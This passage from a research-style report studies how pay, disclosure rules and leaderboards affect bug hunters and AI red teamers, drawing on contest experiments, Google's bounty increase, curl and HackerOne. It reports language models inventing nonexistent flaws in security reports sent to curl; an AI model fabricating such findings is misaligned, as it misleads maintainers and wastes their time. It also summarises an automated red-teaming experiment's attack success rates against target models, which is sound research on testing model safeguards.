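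Public results also encouraged copying when the prize was shared. When each draw had a 75% chance of success, nearly everyone who had failed tried again after hearing that their rival had succeeded, as the model predicts.

Many subjects also entered contests they would probably lose. When a good bag gave only a 5% chance per draw, the first draw was worth less than $2, but about two-thirds of subjects still entered. The procedure may have contributed, because subjects had to cross out a contest to avoid entering it. They also all saw the four rules in the same order, starting with hidden equal sharing, although they could go back and change their answers.

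### News that a rival is ahead

In *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare used puzzles instead of poker chips, which don't allow partial progress. They based their contest on the two-stage model of Bimpikis and colleagues, and paired 360 students in 528 contests. In each puzzle, players had to choose items that reached a target value without exceeding a weight limit. The second puzzle always had a solution, but the first might not. Players knew the chance that the first was impossible, which was zero, 20% or 40%.

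Players competed in pairs, and the first to solve both puzzles won $5. A player could quit at any time before that and earn $1 for solving an easier task alone, but anyone still competing when the rival won got nothing. In some pairs, players learned nothing about each other's progress. In others, they learned immediately when the rival solved the first puzzle, and in the rest, they learned each other's progress at a time announced in advance.

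Delayed news worked best when there was a 40% chance that the first puzzle was impossible. In contests where the puzzle was solvable, delayed news reduced quitting by 18 percentage points compared with no news and raised the chance that at least one player solved it by 15 points. Both differences pass the looser of the two common thresholds for statistical significance after the researchers correct for the number of comparisons. When the chance of impossibility was only 20%, the timing of news made little difference.

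Compared with no news, immediate news made it 12 percentage points more likely that someone solved the first puzzle, although this result is borderline. Among contests where someone did solve it, immediate news made it 29 percentage points less likely that both players reached the second puzzle. The theory had predicted the opposite of both results, but the students tended to continue while their rival was still trying and to quit once the rival moved ahead.

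This seems to conflict with Deck and Kimbrough's finding that public results discouraged people, but the subjects in the two experiments received different information. Deck and Kimbrough's subjects learned that a rival had tried and failed, while the students with puzzles learned that a rival was still trying. An organiser who tells red teamers that forty others are still searching may therefore get a different response from one who announces that forty others have searched and found nothing.

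The students also had a particular reason to quit when they fell behind, since they lost the chance to earn $1 if the rival won. A red teamer who loses a race can usually still take other work, so news of a rival's progress might discourage them less. Mostagir and colleagues suggest two further explanations. The second puzzle left little time to catch up, and a player who saw a rival advance may have concluded that the rival was more skilled, even though the researchers had matched people of similar ability.

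The delay helped only when its length was about right. The researchers set it using the times of the first player to solve each puzzle in the contests without news. Players were 25 percentage points less likely to quit when the announcement came at the time by which 60% of those first solvers had finished than when it came at the 80% point. Waiting until the 70% point brought no significant improvement. A company would need records of similar contests to choose a good date, and it might not have any for a new type of model.

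The disclosure rule that is best for the organiser may not be best for the contestants. In contests that someone won, losers earned about $0.68 a minute with immediate news and $0.27 with none, because with immediate news they could stop early and collect the $1. In contests that nobody finished, immediate news lowered earnings by 16%, since players stayed longer without winning. A company that relies on the same red teamers to return has some reason to avoid wasting their time, even if a less informative rule would bring it more work in a single contest.

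### Leaderboards

A leaderboard shows contestants the score they have to beat. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, studied its effect on 96 students at Purdue University, who competed in pairs over ten rounds. In each round, a student could pay $1 for a random score, and the highest score at the end won $10. Every student played some contests in which they saw only their own scores and some in which they also saw the best score so far.

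The leaderboard reduced the average number of paid attempts per contest by 11%, from 8.50 to 7.54. In a second experiment, in which 172 students competed in groups of four for $30, it reduced attempts by 21%, from 18.83 to 14.93. Most of the drop in the two-person contests came from the leaders. In the sixth round, when the best score was above 15, leaders paid for another attempt 4% of the time, while those behind did so 37% of the time. The average winning score was also lower with the leaderboard.

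Participants in this contest knew that success was possible, unlike those in the poker-chip contest, so discouragement about feasibility can't explain the result. A high score made another attempt less likely to win. In the model that Hudja and colleagues tested, a leaderboard reduces search in a short contest but can increase it in a long one, where people have more time to overtake the leader.

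Evidence from longer contests points the other way. Hudja and colleagues report that Lemus and Marshall (2021) used data from Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, to simulate contests with and without a leaderboard. The leaderboard increased both the number of submissions and the quality of the best one. Lemus and Marshall also ran student competitions, which supported this result. A leaderboard that reduces effort in a one-day red-teaming event might therefore increase it in a contest lasting several months.

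### Instructions given to automated red teamers

In the experiment closest to AI red teaming, Feffer and colleagues varied what red teamers were asked to do, using a language model to simulate the attacker. They designed the experiment after reviewing 38 exercises with human red teamers and 190 automated methods. In that review, they found that instructions differ in thirteen ways, including length, definitions of harm, time limits and incentives.

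The experiment started with five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had written for human red teamers. A model rewrote each set for each combination of three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same model produced 100 attacks from each version against each of five target models. Of these 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results, and another model judged whether each had succeeded.

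| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm: low, medium, high | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Length: short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Examples: absent, present | 14.4%, 21.7% |
| Definition of harm: absent, present | 18.7%, 15.1% |

Instructions with examples had about 1.5 times the success rate of those without. But the researchers directly controlled only the kind of harm and the level of detail. Examples and definitions came with the original five texts, so their apparent effects could reflect other features of those texts. The same is partly true of length.

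The effect of detail also varied by type of harm. Greater detail lowered the success rate from 19.2% to 15.3% for harms to people's autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harms. For psychological harms, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level of detail, then rose to 22.7% at the highest. The main patterns reappeared when Feffer and colleagues used a more advanced model as the attacker, and again when they used it as the target.

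Switching from one kind of harm to another typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as switching from one target model to another (1.31). Together, the four properties in the table accounted for only about 6% of the variation between individual attacks.

Every version of the instructions led to the same number of attacks, so the experiment measures yield separately from effort. With human red teamers, instructions could change both. A helpful example might make someone more productive, encourage them to stay longer, or lead everyone to imitate the same attack, much as shared code narrowed the search on TopCoder. The attacker was a model that could not leave for better-paid work or build a career, so the simulation can't show how people respond to rewards or publication rights. Feffer and colleagues list incentives as "not applicable" to their simulations,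 which they don't regard as a substitute for research with people.

The results make bounty programmes harder to compare. If one programme pays more and also gives clearer examples of what to submit, either could explain a difference in findings. A fair test of pay would have to give everyone the same instructions.

### From programmers and students to red teamers

None of these five experiments randomly assigned red teamers to different pay, publication rights or credit. The TopCoder participants are the most similar to bug hunters because they chose their own hours, competed for hundreds of dollars, and could gain a reputation from the public announcement of the top performers. Their response to early sharing is therefore a reasonable guide to how bug hunters might respond if rivals could immediately read and reuse their findings. The students were already in a laboratory and had only small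 sums at stake, so their choices are better evidence of how people react to news than of how many hours a red teamer would work.

Copying works differently in red teaming than it did on TopCoder, where borrowed code continued to work and a slight improvement to it could win a prize. A company can block a jailbreak once someone reports it, and most bounty programmes don't pay for duplicates. Rivals would therefore gain less from a published jailbreak, unless it taught them a method that worked elsewhere. So sharing might reduce effort less than it did on TopCoder, but it might also bring less benefit.

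A red teamer also chooses what to look for. The TopCoder participants all worked on one problem and received a precise score after every submission, which made it easy to recognise and build on a good idea. Someone searching for an unknown failure may get no sign that they are close, so other people's work might help them more with deciding where not to look than with improving an attack.

No participant in these experiments faced the rules that matter most to red teamers' careers, such as a permanent ban on publishing, a delay of several months before publishing, or the loss of their name on a finding. A trial could test such rules by offering bug hunters the same bounty and instructions, randomly varying their right to publish, and recording hours worked as well as findings. Planted flaws would help separate effort from skill, because the organiser would know what there was to find.

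Rules about sharing within a contest are harder to test than publication rights or credit. If participants can see each other's work, the rule affects the whole group, so a convincing trial needs many separate groups. Boudreau and Lakhani divided 733 people into only three, because they wanted each group to be large enough to resemble a real population of innovators. An organiser can vary publication rights and credit from person to person, provided that participants who receive different terms don't compare them.

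## What happened when rewards were raised or removed

When companies and software projects change what they pay for flaws, their records from before and after show how bug hunters respond when real income is at stake. The timing of these changes isn't random, so other events in the same months can also affect the results. Google raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024, and the open-source project curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026.

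### Google's reward increase

Google had hardly changed the rewards in its main bounty programme since 2013. It then raised them most for flaws in its most important products and barely raised them for flaws in its least important ones. This gave bug hunters a reason to change where they looked as well as how long they searched.

Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google Research, studied the programme's internal records from January 2023 to December 2024. In those two years, 487 people found 957 distinct vulnerabilities. The researchers compared the programme with two other Google programmes whose rewards stayed the same, one for abuse of Google's products and one for open-source software. They ended the main study in 2024 because other companies raised their bounties in 2025 and AI tools for writing bug reports became popular.

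After the increase, the main programme received about 13 more bugs a month, a rise of 37%. The comparison programmes went from 14.9 a month to 16.5, a rise of 11%. Comparing averages can mislead if the count was already growing, so Wang and colleagues also used a regression discontinuity design. This method fits one straight line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the counts from July onwards:

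bugs in month T = α + β₀T + β₁D + β₂DT + error

Here T is the number of months since July 2024 (negative for earlier months), and D is 0 before the increase and 1 afterwards. The coefficient β₁ measures any sudden jump in July, and β₂ measures any change in slope. The jump shows the effect of the higher rewards only if nothing else that affects bug reports changed abruptly at the same time. The change in slope matters because a bug can take months to find, so extra searching in July might not produce reports until the autumn.

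The estimated jump is 13.1 bugs a month (95% confidence interval −2.5 to 28.6). The monthly count also grew faster after July, by an estimated 3.7 extra bugs each month (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 8.0). Both intervals include zero, so there is no firm evidence that the higher rewards increased the total. Six months of data after the change may be too few to detect an effect.

Google also moved its cloud products into a separate programme in October 2024, with similar rewards and fresh publicity. Wang and colleagues count both programmes together in their main results. If they leave out cloud bugs, which had made up roughly 40% of the total, the increase disappears. Perhaps the publicity caused the increase. But Google also offered a large grant to a few of its best bug hunters that December, which drew them away from ordinary bounty work and may have hidden a real increase.

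The evidence is stronger for valuable bugs. Google's reviewers assign each bug a tier based on the importance of the target, and they mark exceptionally good reports as high merit. Bugs in Tier 0, the top tier, rose from 0.33 to 3.33 a month, and high-merit bugs rose from 1.50 to 4.67. In the discontinuity test, Tier 0 bugs jumped by about two a month, a statistically significant increase. Tier 0 and high-merit bugs also increased when the researchers left out cloud bugs.

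At those rates, Google received only about six Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. The reward table's categories also changed in July 2024, so some of the tenfold rise could come from reviewers applying the top label more readily. High merit depends partly on how well the report is written, so its increase may reflect more work on each report as well as better bugs.

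### How strongly findings responded to pay

Wang and colleagues calculated elasticities to compare the response across types of bug, using the average payment per bug as the reward instead of the posted maximum. For Tier 0, the number of bugs rose by 900% and the average payment rose by 124%, from $7,417 to $16,626. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives an elasticity of 7.24. The table shows how the estimates for high-severity and high-merit bugs changed between versions of the paper. The 95% intervals come from the earlier version.

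| Type of bug | Elasticity, latest version | Elasticity, earlier version | 95% interval, earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| High merit | 1.34 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| Tier 0 | 7.24 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

Taken literally, the Tier 0 interval means that doubling the average payment could bring about three to 33 times as many bugs. The researchers calculated the intervals by drawing 500 random samples from the list of bugs. This may understate the uncertainty because it treats each bug as a separate event, although one productive person can account for several.

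The Tier 0 estimate of 7.24 also depends on the formula, which measures each change against its starting value. The starting value for Tier 0 was a third of a bug a month, so even a small increase is a large percentage change. Economists often measure changes against the midpoint between the old and new values instead, which gives an elasticity of about 2.1 with the same figures. Tier 0 bugs still respond far more strongly than bugs in general, but 7.24 is a poor guide to how many more bugs another reward increase would bring in.

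The average payment is also an imperfect measure of the incentive, because it depends on which bugs people find. In the comparison programmes, it rose by 76% although posted rewards had not changed. In the main programme, the shift towards valuable bugs raised the average payment further, which lowers the elasticity for all bugs combined.

Reports of Tier 0 and high-merit bugs seemed to taper off in late 2025, while the total kept growing. Wang and colleagues suggest that valuable bugs may have become harder to find after people reported so many in late 2024. If so, part of the early response came from flaws that bug hunters could have found earlier but had not thought worth the trouble.

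### Veterans and newcomers

Wang and colleagues split the findings between veterans, who had submitted a report before the increase, and newcomers, who first submitted one after it. Veterans found most of the additional high-value bugs. Their total output fell, but no more than it usually does from one half-year to the next as some people leave or run out of ideas. This suggests that veterans moved to more valuable targets. But the records don't include hours, so veterans may also have searched for longer.

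Newcomers contributed an unusually large share of the bugs in the second half of 2024. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a small group of them were much more productive than earlier newcomers. They may have brought more experience, worked longer because the pay was better, or switched from other companies' programmes. The data can't separate these explanations. If many of them switched, some of Google's extra searching came from other companies' programmes, and the total amount of searching may not have grown much.

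Wang and colleagues think two kinds of people take part. Professionals earn much of their income from bounties and compare what different targets pay. Incidental bug hunters come across flaws while using a product, or look for them as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but raising the reward beyond that has little effect on them. Most participants are probably incidental, which would explain why tripling the top reward didn't attract many more people.

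### A weak response across HackerOne

An earlier study, *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021), concluded that bug hunters care little about the size of the bounty. Sridhar and Ng analysed more than 50,000 valid reports submitted to programmes on HackerOne, where Ng worked, from August 2014 to January 2020. They estimated how the number of valid reports a programme received each month varied with the average bounty, the company's size and industry, the programme's age and several other factors.

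Sridhar and Ng's main estimate is that valid reports per month rise by 0.79 for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of the bounty. Doubling the bounty would therefore add about 0.55 valid reports a month. The median programme received four a month, so its elasticity is 0.79 ÷ 4, or about 0.2. When they compare each programme only with itself over time, the coefficient falls to 0.68 and the elasticity to 0.17. They summarise the elasticity as between 0.1 and 0.2.

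To separate cause from effect, the researchers used instrumental variables, which shift a suspected cause but affect the outcome only through that cause. News of data breaches might persuade more companies to open bounty programmes, so the researchers used the number of recent breaches as an instrument for the number of new programmes. They also used a programme's resolution time three months earlier as an instrument for its current resolution time.

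Sridhar and Ng had no instrument for the bounty itself. If companies raise their bounties when reports fall, high bounties will coincide with low report counts and look less effective than they are. They also had no reliable data on severity or on how much of each company's software was open to testing. A programme that pays mainly for severe flaws will have a high average bounty and few reports, because severe flaws are rare. They therefore think they probably underestimated the elasticity.

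Google's figure for all bugs, 0.21, is close to Sridhar and Ng's, despite the different methods and data. The two studies appear to conflict only if one compares Sridhar and Ng's count of all valid reports across many companies with Google's count of its most valuable bugs. Google had been receiving about 35 bugs of all kinds a month, and it then received about three more Tier 0 bugs a month, so a tenfold rise in Tier 0 bugs increased the total by less than 9%. If nothing else had changed, the elasticity of the total with respect to the Tier 0 payment would have been about 0.07, so a study that counts every valid report equally would show little of the change that mattered most to Google.

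HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that newcomers eager for exposure were the least sensitive to the size of the bounty, while the best hackers, who have other options, were more sensitive. Together, the two studies suggest that an AI company offering higher bounties may not get many more reports of minor jailbreaks, but could get more searching for rare, difficult ones if the extra money goes specifically to those.

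### curl ends its bounty

curl is a free tool and software library that other programs use to transfer data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. From April 2019, the project ran a bounty on HackerOne, with money from the Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded scheme. By the time it closed on 31 January 2026, the bounty had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

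In earlier years, more than 15% of reports to curl's bug bounty program had described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Many reports were "AI slop", in which a language model had invented the flaw. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one that cited a function that doesn't exist and a crash that never happened. Stenberg also thought that people were exaggerating minor problems and doing less to help fix them. In its notice about the program's closure, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, curl blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

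The bounty had paid an average of about $1,150 for each confirmed vulnerability. If 5% of reports earned that much, a report was worth about $57 on average. That is poor pay for days of careful work but good pay for a few minutes with a chatbot, even if the chance of success is well below average. curl's seven-member security team had to check the reports, and a single report could take several members hours or days. Stenberg rejected the idea of charging a small fee per report, partly because it would also put off people with real findings.

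Bounties alone can't explain the flood of reports to curl. HackerOne found that report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly at other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node.js and Rails. Some AI-assisted submissions were also useful. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* reports that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good ones that had led to corrections.

### What happened to curl's reports

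When curl ended the bounty, it also asked people to report flaws through GitHub instead of HackerOne. A month later it returned to HackerOne but didn't restore the rewards. Stenberg has published figures at each stage, including in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), *curl security moves again* (2026) and *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

| Period | Reward | Where people reported | Reports received | Share confirmed |
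|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | 3 to 4 a week by September | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Substantially fewer | Not given |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |
| May 2026 | No | HackerOne | More than one a day | Not given |
| July 2026 | No | Closed to reports | None accepted | None |
| First week of August 2026 | No | HackerOne | 7 | 1 of 7 |
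| Several days in October 2026 | No | HackerOne | About 10 a day | Not given |

Reports fell in February, as the project had hoped. But Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026 that it was too early to know whether the drop would last or came from the switch to GitHub, where slop had already begun to arrive. Once curl returned to HackerOne, people sent more reports than they had when it paid for them. One month is too short to be sure, but the change of platform may therefore have reduced reports in February more than the loss of the reward did, perhaps because some people hadn't noticed the move or didn't want to use GitHub.

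Valid findings rose even more than reports did, from at most one vulnerability every five weeks (four reports a week, fewer than 5% confirmed) to about one every week (seven reports a week, 15% confirmed). The bounty had produced 87 vulnerabilities in nearly seven years, while curl's October 2026 release alone fixed 22. An elasticity calculated from these figures would be negative, as if people searched better when unpaid.

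Better AI tools are the most likely explanation. By April 2026, Stenberg believed that almost every report to curl involved AI, and most were high quality. He asked other open-source projects whether they saw the same trend, and 27 confirmed it, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. The poll was informal, and projects that had seen it may have been more likely to answer. Still, so many projects are unlikely to have changed their rewards or reporting platforms in the same few months.

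Under the stopping rule from economic theory, a tool that halves the cost of a week's search encourages as much searching as doubling the reward. Tools can also raise the chance of success, which has the same effect. When tools do both, even a small non-cash reward, such as public credit for finding a flaw in famous software, may keep someone searching.

Some of the search for vulnerabilities in curl no longer depends on individual bug hunters. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl in cooperation with OpenAI and listed 22 issues, as Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026. The project was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability. In November, a free scanning service run by Anthropic sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. curl's maintainers offered no reward for this work, but other organisations supplied the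 labour and computing power.

The improvement in quality is harder to explain. Stenberg wrote in October that slop had practically gone since the spring. Ending the bounty could have driven away people who were only after money, and newer models may also invent fewer flaws. The two changes came within a few months of each other, so curl's figures can't show how much each contributed.

They also can't show whether ending the bounty reduced the search for the most serious flaws, where pay made the most difference at Google. Nearly all the vulnerabilities people reported to curl in 2026 were low or medium severity. The October release fixed one high-severity vulnerability, the first since 2023, and its finder reported it with no prospect of a reward from curl. With a bounty, people might have found more high-severity flaws, or found this one sooner.

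### Closing the door for a month

In July 2026, curl's maintainers took a month off from vulnerability reports because they were exhausted. They expected a backlog when they reopened. If people had kept searching through July at the May rate, they would have had at least thirty reports ready. The first report arrived after half an hour, but only seven came in the first week. In *Daniel's week* of 14 August 2026, Stenberg described the rate as still rather low.

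This suggests that many bug hunters stopped searching curl when nobody would read their reports. They may have moved to other projects, since reports to several other security teams that Stenberg belongs to hardly slowed down. Alternatively, the tools of the time may have already found most of what they could in curl. The surge in October would fit the arrival of better tools.

### Changes to what counts and who can see it

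The flood of reports eventually led curl to change its disclosure rule as well. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that people must report flaws of low or medium severity in public from 26 October 2026. More serious flaws stay private until curl has a fix. Over 90% of recent reports were below high severity, so the change affects most of what people find.

Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes, and accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. Under the new rule, bug hunters get public credit immediately, but rivals can also read their findings at once and will probably use them. Whenever curl published a batch of vulnerabilities under the old rule, people with AI tools used the details to look for similar mistakes. Earlier publication could therefore lead people to search more near known flaws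 without doing much for neglected parts of the code.

curl has also become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. Maintainers now dismiss more of the minor problems that would once have counted as low severity. Of the 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner claimed to have found, they confirmed five, or 11%, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs at all and one as completely wrong. In reports from earlier in the year, about 43% had been ordinary bugs.

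Some of the drop from 15% to 11% could therefore come from the stricter standard. Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but the scanner labeled too many of them as security flaws. A stricter standard can lower the count of valid findings even when the amount of searching and the state of the software stay the same. The same could happen at an AI company that narrows its definition of a valid jailbreak.

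### Other programmes that stopped paying

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, paused payouts in 2026. HackerOne, which runs the program, was worried about getting too many real reports, whereas curl had closed its bounty because too few were real. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne said AI-assisted research had shifted the balance between finding flaws and having the capacity to fix them. Until then, only 20% of payouts had supported fixes.

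The pause also ended rewards at Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project had relied on the Internet Bug Bounty since 2016 and did not choose to stop paying rewards. It still accepts reports through HackerOne. Separately, it has introduced a requirement based on Signal, HackerOne's measure of how reliable a person's past reports have been. This filters out careless reporters without offering rewards, but it may also exclude capable newcomers with no record.

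Node.js could be a better test than curl of what happens when rewards are removed. It stayed on the same platform and lost its funding for reasons outside its control, so the timing had less to do with the quality of the reports it received. Comparing it with similar projects that still pay could control for improvements in AI tools. The Signal requirement would complicate the test if it took effect around the time the rewards ended.

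The problem extends beyond software. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a report that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had temporarily stopped accepting error reports for his books because readers with language models could produce reports faster than he could check them.

When submissions take this little effort to produce, the organiser's capacity to check them limits how much useful searching a bounty can support. AI companies may find checking easier than curl does, because they can rerun a claimed jailbreak against the model automatically. But someone still has to judge whether the answers would give an attacker real help. If that takes an expert hours, a higher reward could increase the backlog faster than the number of confirmed jailbreaks.

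## Records of software bug bounties under different disclosure rules

Google and curl changed what they paid, so we can learn little from their experience about publication rules. Bounty platforms host many programmes with different rules. Comparing these programmes shows which rules are associated with more searching, but not whether the rules caused it, because firms choose their own rules and bug hunters choose their own targets.

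### HackerOne and Wooyun

Wooyun was China's main platform for reporting flaws in websites from 2010 until it closed in 2016. Bug hunters could report a flaw in almost any organisation's site, even one that hadn't asked for reports. The organisation could then claim the report and work with the finder on a fix. If it didn't do so within 45 days, the report became public. On HackerOne, each organisation decides when to open a programme, what people may test and whether to disclose reports.

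Zhao, Grossklags and Liu compared the two platforms in 2015. The figures below come from accounts of their study in Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses* and Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*.

| | HackerOne | Wooyun |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | The organisation | The bug hunter |
| Organisations covered | 99 with public programmes | About 70 times as many |
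| New bug hunters a month | About 75 | Almost 200 |
| Usual reward | Money or recognition | Mostly recognition |

Wooyun attracted more than twice as many new bug hunters as HackerOne, although it rarely offered money. But it covered roughly 7,000 organisations, so it gained only about three a month for every hundred organisations, compared with 76 on HackerOne. Its users searched widely, including on the sites of government bodies, financial institutions and schools. Many of these organisations, especially those with smaller websites, were not prepared to deal with the reports. Zhao still thought giving bug hunters more control could improve the coverage of bounties.

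Over half of the bug hunters had submitted only one report, while the top 100 averaged 147 each. Walshe and Simpson don't separate the two platforms in these figures, but the pattern was probably similar on both. In an earlier study of Wooyun, 3,254 people had disclosed 16,446 flaws, or about five each. Zhao told Dark Reading, in *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures*, that a preliminary look at HackerOne showed "very similar patterns".

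The platforms differed in country, pay and choice of targets as well as in their publication rules. Any of these differences could explain why more people joined Wooyun, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of publication. For example, someone could test a local school's website on Wooyun without waiting for the school to open a programme. Walshe and Simpson point out that Zhao and colleagues did not examine the effect of Wooyun's delayed publication rule.

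That rule also put the bug hunters it seemed to favour at risk. It created conflict with the organisations, which contributed to Wooyun's closure, and police arrested several Wooyun members. A right to publish is less valuable to bug hunters if using it could lead to arrest.

### Written rules on HackerOne

Comparing programmes on a single platform removes some of these differences. In *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*, Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied the rules of 111 public programmes on HackerOne as of January 2016. For 77 of these programmes, they could also count the bugs each firm had fixed and the bug hunters it had thanked since its last major rule change.

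| Subject of the clause | Programmes with the clause | Bugs fixed a year, with and without | Bug hunters thanked a year, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate reports | 35 | 117 and 29 | 79 and 22 |
| Legal action | 17 | 134 and 50 | 95 and 35 |
| Public disclosure | 38 | 102 and 36 | 73 and 24 |

The last row compares firms that addressed publication with firms that said nothing about it, so it is not evidence that letting people publish brings in more bugs. Laszka and colleagues counted any specific statement about public disclosure, including the many that restrict it. The software firm ownCloud, for example, asked for "a reasonable amount of time to resolve the issue" before anyone disclosed it. HackerOne's guidelines already allowed bug hunters to publish 180 days after reporting, so a firm that added a clause may have wanted tighter control.

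The same is true of duplicates. Under its clause, Dropbox rewarded only the first person to report a flaw. Yet programmes with a clause on duplicates fixed four times as many bugs as those without one. Perhaps bug hunters prefer clear terms to generous ones, since clear terms help them judge whether a search is worth their time. Or perhaps firms that write clear terms are also better at running a bounty.

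The programmes with a disclosure clause had about three times as many successful bug hunters as those without one, but the average number of bugs each person found was similar, at 1.4 with the clause and 1.5 without it. If the clause had any effect, it was probably on how many people took part. The records leave out anyone who searched and found nothing, so they can't show how long people persisted.

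Programmes with longer rules also fixed more bugs. Those with more than 750 words fixed an average of 189 a year, compared with 36 for those with 250 to 500 words. A minimum bounty made less difference than length or clauses. Programmes with one fixed 76 bugs a year, and those without fixed 59.

Laszka and colleagues then used a regression on 54 programmes to estimate how each rule related to the number of bugs, holding the other rules constant and adjusting for the average bounty, the programme's age and the popularity of the firm's website. A disclosure clause was associated with 60 more bugs over a programme's history, and a clause on duplicates with 47 more. The standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly 11 to 110 for the disclosure clause and 3 to 92 for the duplicates clause. The estimate for a legal clause was 23 more bugs, but its interval includes zero, so the large gap in the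 table may reflect other differences between the firms. Length no longer had a clear relationship with the number of bugs.

The regression used eleven explanatory variables, which is a lot for 54 programmes, particularly when the rules tend to appear together. Of the 38 programmes with a disclosure clause, 23 also had one on duplicates. The regression also used bugs from each programme's whole history, including those reported before the firm wrote its current rules. A busy programme will have more arguments about duplicates and more requests to publish, and may add clauses in response. Laszka and colleagues repeated the analysis using only reports after the last major rule change. The effects were in the same direction, but the sample was too small for a reliable estimate.

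### Why old programmes go quiet

Zhao and colleagues found that reports were declining in a large portion of HackerOne's public programmes, and took this as a sign that security was improving. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, which Zhao and Grossklags also co-wrote, offers another explanation, that bug hunters leave for newer programmes.

The study covers 35 public programmes on HackerOne from late 2013 to early 2016. On average, weekly discoveries fell in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch. The rate therefore fell by about 24% each time a programme's age doubled, and after a year it was about a fifth of its first-week level. Some programmes were exceptions, such as Twitter's, where the discovery rate stayed nearly constant, and that of the Russian social network VKontakte, where it peaked months after launch.

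The researchers' model starts with one person searching one programme. After k bugs, the chance of finding another is P(k), and each discovery reduces it by the same proportion:

P(k+1) = β × P(k), where β is less than 1

Success makes a bug hunter's next search harder, whereas in the economists' stopping rule a searcher becomes pessimistic after failing. Each hunter has particular skills and habits of thought, and once they have found the flaws these reveal, they have trouble finding others. Someone with different skills may still find plenty.

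In the hypothetical sequence below, β is 0.7, each search takes a week, and the reward rises by 10% after every bug. The last column is the chance multiplied by the reward.

| Bugs already found | Chance of another this week | Reward for the next bug | Expected reward from the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 70% | $1,100 | $770 |
| 2 | 49% | $1,210 | $593 |
| 3 | 34% | $1,331 | $457 |
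| 4 | 24% | $1,464 | $352 |

If a week of the bug hunter's time costs $400, they stop after four bugs, even though they have a 24% chance of finding a fifth in the next week. Suppose ten people with different skills all stop at this point. If their chances are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them would have found another bug with one more week of work. The firm sees only that reports have stopped, and could easily conclude that its software is secure.

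Bug hunters leave a programme sooner when new ones open. If an untouched programme opens with the same rewards, the first week spent on it is worth $1,000. A bug hunter who can switch freely will move after finding one bug in the old programme, because another week there is worth only $770, even though that exceeds the value of their time.

In the HackerOne data, the frequency with which people reached their kth bug within a single programme fell as k^−1.85, while their total reward rose as k^1.40. The product of these two, which the study uses as the expected payoff, fell as k^−0.45, so at ten bugs it was about 35% of its value at one. Across all programmes, the payoff rose slowly with the number of bugs, which gives people a reason to spread their work over several firms.

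These frequencies don't show whether people stopped reporting bugs because more were hard to find or because they quit looking. Someone who quits after two bugs looks the same in the data as someone who searches for months without finding a third. The researchers had no information on hours spent searching, which they list among the data they would most like to have.

The study also has more direct evidence that people move. In its simplest regression, each new programme that opened in a month was associated with 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Newer programmes lost the most, although the researchers had expected older ones to. In the regression that compares each programme with itself over time, a brand-new programme lost about 1.2 reports per launch and a year-old one lost about 0.3, and the loss disappeared at around 16 months. Perhaps the people most willing to move had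 already left the older programmes.

Later records suggest that this movement has limits. Walshe and Simpson found that four of six programmes had an early surge of reports, followed by a fairly steady rate of discoveries. The delivery firm Postmates paid $26,124 for 75 vulnerabilities in its programme's first week. Wachs found that bug hunters on HackerOne increasingly returned to the same firms. Among people with at least two reports in a year, the average number of reports per firm rose from between two and three in the early years to nearly four by 2020 and 2021. Some may have learned which firms suited their skills or treated them well.

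The owner of a quiet programme can try to find out whether anyone is still looking for bugs. *Given Enough Eyeballs* recommends recruiting people who are new to the programme, pointing them to recently changed code and temporarily raising rewards after a major update. The owner could also plant a flaw and see whether anyone reports it, a method economists have proposed to encourage searching. Laszka and colleagues describe how the payments company Square hid a flag in its system and offered $1,000 to whoever found it. If nobody claims a flag that a competent searcher should find, probably few people are looking.

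### Publication deadlines

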